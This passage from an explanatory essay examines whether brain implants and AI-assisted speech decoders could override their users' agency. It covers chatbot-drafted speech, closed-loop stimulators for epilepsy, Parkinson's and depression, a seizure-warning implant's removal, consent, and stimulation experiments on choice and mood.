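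Executory control is difficult partly because the part of the brain that controls speech is also active when a person hears speech, so a poor decoder might print a visitor's words as the user's. Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, describes a Stanford interface that detects inner speech, which could spare users the effort of trying to move their mouths. But people say many things to themselves that they don't mean to say aloud, as Armando did when he thought of "leave". One proposed safeguard is a separate start and stop signal, such as an attempted hand movement, that the software can easily distinguish from attempted speech.

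### Whether borrowed words change the speaker

Nita Farahany's worry about the Grok case goes beyond any particular message. Her argument, as she gave it to Scientific American, has roughly four steps:

1. A chatbot built into a BCI could mediate everything its user says, whereas most people use AI only for some of their writing.
2. The chatbot's design and biases would then have an outsized influence on what the user ends up saying.
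3. People absorb what they express into their identity, and it "unconsciously shapes" who they are.
4. The chatbot would therefore mould how the user thinks.

She adds that the effect would be stronger if the AI acted on intentions or preconscious ideas, and she wants the law to require developers to act in users' best interests.

The first step is plausible for someone with no other way to speak, but less so for Harrell, whose software uses a language model for every sentence but doesn't compose his replies. The second step is also plausible, and there is some evidence for it from co-writing experiments with people who have no implant. A chatbot could have this effect without pushing a political opinion. If its drafts are always a little more cheerful or conciliatory than what the user would have said, friends will come to see the user as more cheerful or conciliatory too.

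Her third step needs a qualification. People say plenty of things that don't become part of who they are. Actors deliver lines for years, and nobody supposes that Bennett took on the views in her practice sentences. The claim is more convincing for words that people present as their own and then have to live with. If the volunteer sends a draft saying he has forgiven his brother, his brother will act as if he has, and the volunteer may find it easier to forgive him than to take the words back. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe the same process when they imagine a user deciding afterwards to stand by what the device said.

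Even if every step of the argument holds, the chatbot would be influencing him gradually, which is less than a takeover as long as he has agreed to the drafting and can still correct it. Parents, friends and newspapers also shape how people express themselves. His situation would be closer to dependence, though depending on one company's chatbot for every conversation would still be serious.

The user's ability to reject a draft is a good defence of drafting when rejecting is quick and he has time to read, but in a live conversation he may have neither the time nor the energy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, want AI agents to become active partners in brain interfaces, yet they concede that users may have to keep watching for plausible inventions, which could make them "supervisors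 rather than beneficiaries". They suggest that the agent should state how confident it is and ask when the signal is ambiguous. That would help with misread commands, but less with a sensible draft that differs slightly from what the user would have said.

People have long signed letters that their secretaries wrote. Nobody thinks a manager has lost her agency because an assistant knows how she declines invitations. But she can usually write the letter herself, and she can tell the assistant to make the tone less apologetic, so the comparison works best for an implant user who can do both. Human help isn't always better. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card), a post Harrell wrote partly with his implant, he recalls that before he had it, "a tiny percentage" of what he wanted to express got through, "painstakingly translated" by someone else. An expert interpreter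 of his speech managed 6.8 words a minute.

The most persuasive reply is that the alternative may be silence. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite the argument that language models increase users' control, because they make speech more accurate than brain signals alone could. This seems right for decoding. Harrell can read to his daughter and help her with problems at school, and he says of talking with his family, "Now I am part of the conversation." Being unable to answer also shapes a person's identity, probably more than an imperfect language model does.

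The reply is weaker as a defense of drafting, because drafting is not the only alternative to silence. Harrell so far speaks at only a third of full conversational speed, but he does it with words he attempted himself. The Neuralink volunteer may have no comparable decoder, and if so, he has good reason to accept Grok's help. If he could get one, speed alone would be a poor reason to let a chatbot write most of what he says, though he might still prefer it for small talk.

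## Implants that advise or adjust without being asked

A cursor or speech decoder acts only when its user tries to do something, whereas closed-loop stimulators and seizure-warning implants act without being prompted. The person delegated the decision about when to act, usually once, in a clinic, months or years earlier. Premise 1 of the argument for takeover fails for these devices if that delegation counts as endorsement, but premise 5 holds if the person can't take it back.

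### Current at the start of a seizure

The RNS (responsive neurostimulation) System, made by NeuroPace, has the longest record. The FDA approved it in 2013 for adults whose epilepsy drugs don't control their seizures. A surgeon fits a stimulator into the skull and runs leads to the one or two places where the seizures begin. *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* explains that the electrodes record continuously. The physician decides which patterns predict a seizure in that patient and programs the device to stimulate whenever it detects one of those patterns. Later the physician can adjust the stimulation to suppress seizures better.

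In the main trial, surgeons implanted the system in 191 people, and for 12 weeks neither the patients nor their assessors knew whose device was stimulating. Seizures fell by 37.9% in those who received stimulation and by 17.3% in those who didn't, according to *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*, so a little under half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The proportion of patients who responded well was no higher with stimulation than without it. Once everyone received stimulation, the reduction grew to 44% after one year and 53% after two. By the ninth year the median reduction was about 75%, according to *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*. These later figures have no comparison group, so they are better evidence of how patients fared than of how much stimulation helped.

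### Following a rhythm in Parkinson's disease

Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which the FDA approved in February 2025, tracks the beta rhythm, brain activity at 13 to 30 cycles a second that is associated with slowness and stiffness. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the device can respond. In both, it measures the strength of the patient's beta rhythm and compares it with limits that a clinician has set.

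With a single threshold, the device raises the current when the beta rhythm goes above the threshold and lowers it when the rhythm falls below. It responds fast enough to shorten beta bursts that last longer than half a second. With two thresholds, the device raises the current when the rhythm is above the upper one, lowers it when the rhythm is below the lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between. In this mode it updates only every 2.5 to 5 minutes, which is often enough to follow the rise and fall of the patient's medication.

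There is very little AI in either version. Among the main devices that act unprompted, the one that relied most on machine learning could only give advice:

| Device | What it detects | What it does | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive stimulation for epilepsy | Patterns that come before the patient's seizures | Sends current to the place where seizures start | A physician chooses the patterns |
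| Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease | The strength of the beta rhythm | Raises or lowers the current | A clinician sets one or two thresholds |
| Seizure-warning implant (trial ended) | Activity that comes before the patient's seizures | Warns the patient through a handheld unit | A program learns from the patient's recordings |
| Closed-loop stimulation for depression (experimental) | Activity that goes with the patient's low mood | Sends short bursts of current | Researchers derive a pattern from days of recordings |

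A simple rule can still go wrong. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and movement can contaminate the beta signal and trigger or suppress stimulation for no medical reason. Beta is also only a stand-in for what the patient cares about. It explains about 17% to 20% of the differences between patients in the severity of their movement symptoms. It may track changes within one patient more closely, but it is a poor guide to tremor. This is a mild form of premise 4, since the device regulates a signal that can differ from the patient's own aim.

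The largest home trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had conventional stimulators. On average, adaptive stimulation added about 1.4 hours a day in which they moved well without troublesome involuntary movements, but individual results varied widely. Compared with conventional stimulation, the two-threshold version gave 22 people more good hours and 13 people fewer. The single-threshold version did better for 13 and worse for 16.

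About 45% of the patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that the diaries missed benefits such as steadier symptoms or a greater feeling of control. Hope may have contributed too, because patients knew when they were on the new treatment. In a smaller unblinded study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to keep the adaptive setting, although only three had clearly improved. Patients could compare the two treatments and choose, and nobody overruled those who had recorded more good hours with the other one, which is good evidence against premise 5 for this device.

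### An implant that only gave warnings

The first implant to predict seizures in people left the response to the patient. Surgeons at three Australian centres implanted it in 15 patients whose seizures had continued despite treatment. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit below the collarbone, which passed them to a handheld device. A program trained on each patient's recordings estimated when a seizure was likely, and the device signalled this with a light or a sound so that the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

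Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 patients. Four said the device made them more confident or more in control. Patient 1 felt able to "push on" with what he wanted to do, including playing cricket. Patient 6, the epilepsy patient who said she had found herself with the device, recalled that it was "like an alien at first" and later like a teddy bear that was there every night. In the end, she said, "it became me". She could bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

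Patient 3 had coped by pretending that her epilepsy didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red", and it made her feel sick and different all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. She said she had no control over what she was going to do, and she recognised that an earlier depression had returned. The implant could not move her, stimulate her or stop her doing anything, but it took away her ability to ignore her illness, which was enough to make her feel powerless. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that trials might reasonably turn away people who already struggle to reconcile their illness with their self-image.

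They are also cautious about Patient 6, the happiest patient, who said that nothing could stop her. They took this as a possible sign that she had a distorted view of what she could do. That seems a little harsh on someone describing relief, but they are right that an interview can't show how accurate her confidence was.

The interviews contain little about how patients decided whether to obey a warning. Patient 4 mostly did not obey them, saying "I just kept on doing my own thing," and the device never became part of how this patient saw themselves. The other patients describe general confidence rather than particular decisions. Distinguishing sensible trust from mere obedience would require knowing what each patient did after each warning and how often the warnings were false.

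*Why Won't You Listen To Me?* (2023) warns that a device's predictions could supplant the user's own choice. In *Does AI Brain Implant Compromise Agency?* (2020), Miletić and Gilbert describe this problem as a paradox in which more accurate predictions leave a rational person less room to decide against them. They still conclude that such a device may enhance self-determination, because it directs the person to the best options for reaching her own goal.

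An implant's warning can leave a person almost no reasonable choice even though the decision still depends on her own values. Suppose a woman loves swimming and thinks a seizure in the water would be 1,000 times as bad as missing a swim. She should then swim only if the chance of a seizure is below 1 in 1,000. On most days it is 1 in 2,000, so she swims. If the implant estimates today's risk at 1 in 20, she has almost no reasonable choice but to stay out. But the implant supplied only that estimate, and she decided how bad a seizure would be compared with missing a swim. A woman who cared less about the danger, or who was deciding whether to bake a cake, could see the same warning and carry on.

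A red light gives her less than that. Somebody had to decide how high the risk must be before the light comes on, and so how many needless warnings are acceptable to avoid missing one seizure. If she acts on every red light, she is following that person's view of the trade-off rather than her own. Showing her the estimated risk, or letting her set the warning level, would let her make that decision herself.

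### When the device is taken away

NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, ran out of money. Rita Leggett, a participant known in the research literature as Patient R, had used her device for two years and called it "as dependable as time itself", according to the Star-Telegram. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, describe the removal of her implant as non-voluntary. Leggett said she had lost "a part of me".

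Gilbert, Ienca and Cook discuss her case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on interviews with one participant over six years. The device gave her new capacities to act, which she came to experience as part of a continuous self. When it was removed, she lost those capacities and suffered lasting trauma, which the researchers see as potential evidence that the removal infringed her human rights. On this account, an implant can harm self-determination by first expanding it and then making it dependent on someone else.

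The first half of that argument counts against the fear of takeover. The device did not replace her judgement while it was working, and she said she made better decisions with it. Her attachment to it also deserves more weight than a stimulated patient's might, because the implant gave her information without stimulating the brain she used to judge it. The harm came from people, money and a trial that had no way to keep her device running.

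It is harder to say whether removal violated a right. She had joined a trial, and an implant that nobody maintains has its own dangers. Zhao and Lin accept that consent to the trial can be valid, but argue that it shouldn't settle whether the device is later removed. A participant can't know at the outset what living with the device will be like, and by the end it may have become part of how she acts. They want trials to ask for consent again periodically, and to treat leaving the research and giving up the implant as separate decisions. This is sensible even if a device can't become part of a person, because a participant may come to rely on it every day.

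In *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*, a 2025 conference abstract, Gilbert reports something similar in a quadriplegic BCI user. The patient felt empowered and came to experience the device as part of the self. Gilbert also describes risks of overreliance, "borderline addiction" and distress if the device is abruptly disconnected. He calls the condition "being-of-the-loop", in which user and AI together have an agency that neither would have alone. The abstract is short, covers one patient and has no measurements, so it is hard to tell unhealthy attachment from the distress that most people who can't move would feel on losing a device that let them act.

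### Consent given once

The main reply to worries about delegation is that people can consent to a policy as well as to individual acts. Patients with cardiac pacemakers, for example, don't approve each pulse. A two-threshold stimulator that updates every 2.5 to 5 minutes can change its current 288 to 576 times a day, and approving each change would leave a patient little time for anything else. With standing consent, she decides once that the device should make these changes.

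*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* supports this by distinguishing levels of delegation. People can delegate nearly all choices about the means to an end they have set, as drivers do with a driver-assistance system. A self-driving car that picks a detour is choosing between intermediate goals, so its passenger must be able to interrupt it. People can't delegate the moral judgement about which ends are worth having at all. On this view, a seizure-stopping implant is mostly like driver assistance, provided the patient can turn it off. In one early article, Gilbert warned that over-reliance on predictive implants may threaten autonomy. In another, which drew on a study of patients with the devices, Gilbert (2015) called them "an indispensable feature of autonomy".

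The people who build adaptive stimulators worry more about consent than the pacemaker comparison suggests. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive stimulation. Three quarters raised informed consent and patients' understanding as a concern, and 57% raised autonomy and control. One said of agreeing to automatic adjustment that "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point." Another proposed that the device tell patients what it is about to do so they can override it. A third thought the concern was much smaller because patients in these trials carry a controller and can switch back to conventional stimulation at any time.

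Giving patients more control isn't always the right solution. Some of the researchers would not let people with obsessive-compulsive disorder turn up stimulation of the brain's reward system, in case they abused it. Patients also disagree about how much control they want. Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with conventional stimulators about a closed-loop version that they would control through their own brain signals. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) reports that some welcomed it and hoped it would help them express themselves, while others feared it would distort their sense of self. Patients can also exercise autonomy by leaving the settings to clinicians, which most patients in Klein's research preferred, according to Muñoz and colleagues.

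Standing consent seems sufficient when the patient knows the range within which the device will act, can withdraw consent, and keeps the judgement needed to do so. Current devices for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease largely meet these conditions, apart from occasional unwanted effects on mood. A self-learning program like patient X's would make the first condition harder to meet. *From trade-offs to translation* (2026) argues that one-time consent is insufficient for systems that keep adapting, and that users and clinicians must be able to audit them over time.

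### When the device treats mood

The last condition is harder to meet in depression. A researcher in Muñoz and colleagues' study imagined a patient saying, "A tremor doesn't represent me. It's a dysfunction." Few people would say that as readily about their mood, which also affects how they judge the treatment.

*Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes how a team at the University of California, San Francisco, is testing closed-loop stimulation in people whose depression has resisted other treatments. Surgeons first place ten temporary electrodes in the patient's brain. Over ten days in hospital, the researchers stimulate different sites to find one that lifts the patient's mood, and they look for brain activity that indicates when the depression is worse. Surgeons then replace the electrodes with a NeuroPace stimulator, a device also used to treat epilepsy.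 One lead detects that activity, and another delivers current when it appears.

By 2024 the team had enrolled four people, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. Stimulation of at least one site repeatedly produced an immediate improvement, and intermittent bursts triggered by the signal could control the depression. Four people are too few to show that it works in general. Continuous stimulation for depression also looked good in early studies, but two large trials stopped early when interim results showed no significant advantage over the control group, as *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports.

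One patient whose severe depression lifted said that the implant had changed her lens on life, according to Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression*. The change helped her, but if she approves of the treatment, she does so with judgement the treatment altered. A rule that counts approval only when the device hasn't affected the judgement behind it would exclude hers. Relying on her earlier judgement is no better, since severe depression can also distort judgement, making people refuse help because they feel they don't deserve it or can't imagine it working.

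At most, a doctor can check whether a patient's judgments with and without stimulation agree. Before surgery, the patient could say what she wants from the treatment and what would count as too much, such as sleeping three hours a night or giving away her savings. Her doctors could ask her again with stimulation on, and again after a pause if a pause is safe. If she wants the treatment each time, for reasons she recognises as hers, the stimulation is unlikely to be the only reason she wants it. If she wants it only while stimulation is on, her doctors should give more weight to the limits she set before surgery. A relative who knows those limits could tell the doctors if she exceeds them, since she might not.

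A patient who endorses the treatment may still not endorse every burst of stimulation. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes a hypothetical patient who attends a funeral with an implant that treats her depression automatically. She ought to be sad there, but the implant records her brain activity, not where she is, so it could treat her grief as depression. A researcher told Muñoz and colleagues about the opposite mistake, in which a device misclassifies a happy weekend at a family wedding as the start of hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and brings the depression back.

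Asking her before each burst would prevent both errors, but the same article concedes that this is impractical several times a day, and that someone who is depressed must first be willing to activate the device. A pause button would help with occasions she can foresee, such as funerals and weddings. It would help less on an ordinary day when she has good reason to be sad, doesn't know that the implant has intervened, and finds that she no longer minds. If that happened often, and neither she nor her doctor could detect it, it would meet the definition of hijacking, even if the cause were a badly set threshold and not elaborate AI.

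### What the studies left out

Few clinical trials have examined such effects. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies of closed-loop devices in people and found one with a dedicated assessment of ethical questions. On ethics, most of the others reported only that an ethics board had approved the work. None explicitly discussed patients' self-determination or evaluated how the device affected core aspects of their identity. Five went beyond recording consent and examined how patients decided to take part.

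A missing ethics section doesn't prove that the researchers were indifferent, since clinical papers are short and the people Muñoz and colleagues interviewed had clearly thought about these problems. The missing measurements are more serious. Of the 66 studies, 56 dealt with adverse effects, but only 15 assessed quality of life after treatment. Whether patients are aware of the stimulation bears directly on premise 3. Some studies reported that patients didn't notice the system working and others that patients could tell when it was on, but one noted that it had collected no data on the question.

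The review also includes little research on mood, despite its size. Nearly all the studies concerned epilepsy, tremor or Parkinson's disease, and 21 of them tested stimulators on the vagus nerve, which runs through the neck. Only one involved people with depression, and it used feedback from a brain scanner rather than an implant.

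## Whether stimulation could plant a choice or a thought

A stimulator for depression changes the mood in which its user judges the treatment, but that is a long way from choosing what the user thinks. People who worry about hijacking have several feats in mind, some much harder than others. In rising order of difficulty, a device might:

- force a movement
- produce a sensation or an urge
- shift someone's mood, or the odds that they choose one thing over another
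- install a specific belief or plan

Researchers have used brain stimulation to force movements, produce urges and change moods in people, and to bias choices in monkeys. Nobody has reported using it to implant a belief chosen by the researcher in any species.

### Movements and urges

Fritsch and Hitzig stimulated the brains of dogs in 1870, and their work led others to map the primate motor cortex, according to *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*. A strong current can replace the brain's own command rather than just add a twitch to what an animal is already doing. It sets off spikes that travel the wrong way along nerve fibres and cancel the natural spikes they collide with. Physiologists call this "neural hijacking", as Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*.

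People don't always notice a forced movement. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Four received current in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and three in the parietal cortex, according to The Psychologist. The premotor patients moved their hands, arms or mouths without realising it. One flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, then told the surgeons that he had felt nothing, as Yong (2009) recounts in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. By contrast, a BCI user quoted by Gilbert noticed when a decoder's false alarm caused a movement the user hadn't commanded. The user found it "a little bit jarring" and wondered whether the computer had made the mistake.

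By contrast, parietal stimulation made patients feel a strong desire to move an arm, a hand, a foot or their lips, but they stayed still. With more current, they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One man first reported a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger current, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

That is the closest anyone has come to planting an intention that feels like the person's own. The patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, but their urges did not lead to movement. In 1991, Itzhak Fried had produced urges by stimulating the supplementary motor area, further forward in the brain. His patients moved at higher currents, but they felt the urges as irrepressible and beyond their own will. To control someone's movements unnoticed, an implant would have to create an urge that felt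 natural and also led to action, and neither experiment achieved that.

The man's question is also revealing. The current convinced him that he had spoken, but it gave him no words.

### Tilting a monkey's choice

To test whether current can change a decision, researchers need a decision they can measure. Salzman, Britten and Newsome trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots and look at one of two lights to show which way it was drifting. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, so the researchers could adjust the difficulty by changing how many moved together. A monkey got a drink when it was right.

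*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) explains why the experiment was feasible. In a visual area called MT, cells that respond to the same direction of motion sit together in columns. The researchers placed an electrode in one column and, on half the trials, delivered a 10-microamp current while the dots were on the screen. In earlier work, a current of that size had directly excited only cells within about a tenth of a millimetre of the electrode.

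The current significantly changed the monkeys' judgements at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those 30, it pushed them towards the direction the stimulated cells responded to. In one experiment the push was as strong as if an extra 7.7% of the dots had moved that way, and in another 20.1%. The second figure is large, given that in one of the team's recording sessions a monkey needed only 6.1% of the dots to move together to get the direction right 82% of the time. The monkeys had no reason to follow the current's push, because they missed a drink whenever it led them to a wrong answer.

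Ballesta and colleagues tried to change what monkeys wanted, rather than how they judged what they saw. They offered the monkeys two juices in varying amounts. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, track how much each offer is worth to the animal. But the cells for the two juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't excite one group without the other. The researchers found two ways around this.

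One was timing. They showed the offers one after the other and delivered a strong current, usually 125 microamps, during one of them. Current during the first offer made the monkeys choose the second more often, and current during the second made them choose the first more often. The current seems to have disrupted the monkeys' valuation of whichever juice was on the screen. In one typical session, the bias towards the second offer rose from 0.02 to 0.07, on a scale where zero means the order makes no difference. The effect was small but consistent across sessions.

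The other way was to control the menu. Orbitofrontal cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same amount of extra firing stands for more value when the range is wide:

added value = (extra firing ÷ the cells' full range of firing) × range of values on offer

Suppose the current adds 5% of the cells' full range of firing. If the grape juice offers span 10 units of value and the apple juice offers span 4, the current adds 0.5 units to grape and 0.2 to apple, a net advantage of 0.3 for grape. Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys, using 50 microamps, and choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the ranges explained about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift between sessions. Although the current was weak and indiscriminate,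 the experimenters could predict which way it would tilt the choice because they had set the range of offers for each juice.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who led the work, told WashU Medicine that the same circuit underlies people's choices of investments and election candidates, and probably of careers and spouses. The experiment involved choices between juices, so extending it to those decisions is a big step. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or inactivating the region has had conflicting effects on choice, and that several other regions also represent value. One second of stimulation can matter a great deal to a choice made in a second, but probably matters less to a decision like whom to marry, which a person can reconsider the next day.

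### Despair within five seconds

The clearest evidence that electrical current can change a person's mood came from a routine test, which Bejjani and colleagues described in 1999. The patient was a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Ten days after her surgery, doctors were testing which contacts on her electrodes best relieved her symptoms. Within five seconds after they switched on one contact, she leaned to the right, began to cry, and said that she no longer wished to live and that "everything is useless."

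When the doctors stopped the current, her despair lifted within 90 seconds. For the next five minutes she was mildly euphoric, joking with the examiner and pulling his tie. With her permission they repeated the stimulation twice, and the despair returned each time, while sham stimulation had no effect. Schildkrout writes in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* that the current probably affected only about a cubic millimetre of tissue. Stimulation through a contact 2 mm away caused no distress, and a combination of contacts that included this one worked so well that she could stop all her medication within a month.

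Because the doctors could turn the despair on and off, there is little doubt that the current caused it. For a few minutes she also believed that she was worthless and that living was pointless. She supplied those beliefs herself, as severely depressed people do, so nobody had to encode them in the current.

She was in hospital, where the people who controlled the switch were watching her, but a slower change at home is harder to trace to stimulation. In the interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described impulsive behaviour, irritability or excessive euphoria after treatment began. One patient recalled, "I drove everyone crazy in the hospital." Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Some of the changes exaggerated traits that had already developed during the illness.

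Reducing stimulation can also be dangerous. *Acute Depression and Suicidal Attempt Following Lowering the Frequency* describes a patient who became acutely depressed and attempted suicide after the stimulation frequency was lowered. This single case complicates premise 5 of the argument for takeover, that the person could not readily correct the system or switch it off, because a patient may have a working off switch and still be unable to use it safely.

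### How common personality change is

Sudden episodes like the 1999 case are well documented, but it is much less clear how often stimulation changes someone's personality. In a sceptical review, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that ethicists had overstated the evidence for such changes. They said that papers on the ethics greatly outnumbered studies of patients, and that ethicists had relied too heavily on striking cases, such as a patient who felt like an "electric doll". They were partly concerned that unsubstantiated fears might lead patients to refuse a useful operation. Gilbert does not deny that stimulation has psychiatric effects, and his lecture slides quote the 1999 case at length.

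Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018) that concerns about personality change had been exaggerated but were not baseless. They agreed that claims should match the evidence, and added that some trial designs are better than others at detecting personality changes. This seems right, because a shortage of good studies is a reason not to say that personality change is common, but it doesn't show that it is rare.

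*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, a small newer study, illustrates the difficulty. It compared 17 people who had deep brain stimulation with 15 who received a Parkinson's drug through a pump. Twelve of the 17 stimulation patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 close relatives said the patient had become more neurotic. But 10 of the 15 pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains, reported becoming less conscientious, about the same proportion as in the stimulation group (11 of 17). Everyone also described the changes from memory, typically four years after treatment began in the stimulation group.

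The disease may explain part of this. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that Parkinson's and the side effects of its treatment can both alter mood, personality and thinking. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* gives three ways a stimulator might change someone. The current may affect circuits for emotion and thought that lie next to those for movement, living with a device in the brain may unsettle the person's identity, and their work and relationships may change after treatment. Only the first could be a hijacking. In the third case, for example, a man who leaves his wife because he can now manage alone is acting for his own reasons.

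In psychiatric treatment, stimulation is meant to change a patient's thoughts and behavior. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that suppressing obsessive thoughts lets patients behave more in line with their own desires. By Frankfurt's test, this makes them freer, provided they endorse the result. But *Becoming more oneself?*, which reports the experiences of 18 such patients, discusses how hard it is to define personality change in people with psychiatric disorders.

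How common these changes are matters a great deal to anyone considering the operation, but less to the hijacking claim, because one well-controlled case is enough to show that current in the wrong place can change what a person wants.

### Thoughts nobody chose

Stimulation sometimes produces experiences much richer than an urge to move. Popa, Donos and colleagues (2016) report in *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* that three patients had intrusive thoughts when doctors stimulated the prefrontal region before epilepsy surgery. *Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces* describes much older work in which six patients saw figures such as people and animals during stimulation. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports that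 two people with post-traumatic stress disorder had vivid mental imagery during stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but remained fully aware of what was real.

Since the late 1930s, patients have also described what seem to be flashbacks. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, considers the possibility that in many of these cases the current causes some other mental event, which the patient mistakes for a memory, perhaps influenced by the conversation with the surgeon. If so, stimulation can help to create a false belief about the past. But the surgeon hasn't chosen the belief, and an ordinary question may have contributed to it.

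The researchers did not decide in advance what the patient would think in any of these cases. To plant the belief that a patient's brother is a thief, for example, they would have to specify that content and fit it to what the patient already knows about the brother. The belief would also have to survive the patient's doubts and last after the current stopped. The woman's despair in 1999 ended less than two minutes after the current was turned off.

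The largest of these mapping studies also suggests that thoughts would be hard to plant. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020) collected people's reports after stimulation at 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Sites in the networks involved in the most abstract thinking were the least likely to produce a reportable effect, and the effects there varied widely. These results are much weaker evidence against tilting choices, because someone whose preference had shifted slightly might have nothing to report.

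### Whether the current is too crude

Takashi Kozai, who develops brain electrodes at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that people who fear mind control misunderstand what stimulation is. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) compares the brain to an office building. Normally one office sends a request to another, where people know who sent it and what to do with it. Stimulation is like putting a charge on the wires in the walls. Lights flicker and speakers crackle in every connected office, so people know there was a message but not what it means.

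Kozai's evidence comes from touch and vision. Current in the hand area of the brain may feel like buzzing at one electrode, tapping at the next and cooling at another further away. In the visual area, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, and the spots don't combine into a face. Engineers can't predict what a person will feel. "We send the stimulation, and ask what they felt," he writes. He estimates that a seamless artificial world would take millions of electrodes, which would not fit in the skull without destroying or displacing most of the brain.

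Months of work have produced only a buzz in one finger, which is a strong argument that nobody is close to installing a specific belief, such as a political opinion. The monkey experiments with moving dots show that current can convey specific content where similar cells sit together, but no such column of cells is known for a belief like distrust of one's brother.

The argument is much weaker against steering, because steering someone doesn't require sending them a message. The current in Ballesta and colleagues' experiments was as indiscriminate as Kozai describes, exciting the cells for both juices, but it still shifted choices in a predictable direction. The woman in 1999 received no message either, and within seconds she wanted to die. Kozai's examples are all sensations, where a crude signal gives a crude result, but such a signal can have a large effect on mood because mood affects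 everything a person thinks about.

A learning system could make this pressure more effective by trying different settings, measuring the response and keeping whatever worked. It could adjust the strength of the current, for example. *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation* (Yih, Beam and colleagues, 2019) found that this affected how intense people's feelings were. Patient X's hypothetical implant, which learned to stimulate her reward circuitry, works this way and doesn't need a theory of what she believes.

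How well this would work depends on how quickly the system gets feedback. Suppose a setting raises the chance that a man gambles on a given evening from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the system would need about 1,600 evenings with the setting and 1,600 without, which would take nearly nine years. If the setting raised the chance to 70%, about 90 evenings of each would be enough, or six months. A brain signal associated with craving or low mood would provide feedback much faster. A device that measured it every five minutes would have 3,200 readings in 11 days, although it would need more readings because those taken so close together are not independent.

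A learning implant would probably get good at controlling mood long before it could control any particular behaviour. It would have more success with things a person does many times a day than with rare decisions such as votes. To favour one option over another, it would also need to know what the person was considering at that moment, as Ballesta and colleagues did when they timed the current to an offer. Nobody has demonstrated such a system in a person.

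| Feat | Where researchers have shown it | Does crude stimulation rule it out? | Would repeated, adjusted pressure achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a movement | People and other animals | No | It isn't needed |
| Producing a sensation or urge | People | No, but the results are simple | It might find more effective settings |
| Shifting a mood or the odds of a choice | Moods in people, choices in monkeys | No | Plausibly, and faster for moods than for choices |
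| Installing a specific belief or plan | Nowhere | Yes, with any electrodes now in prospect | No, though it could encourage beliefs that fit a mood |

A device could get around Kozai's objection to planted beliefs because it would not have to encode a message electrically if the person could hear it in the normal way. It could lift their mood whenever they heard one side of an argument and let it sink when they heard the other. This is speculative, and the persuasion would still have to come mostly from the words. But speaking to someone and shifting their mood are each much easier than writing a belief into their brain, and the person could sincerely say that they had listened to both sides and made up their own mind.

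## Who could turn an implant against its user, and how many people it could reach

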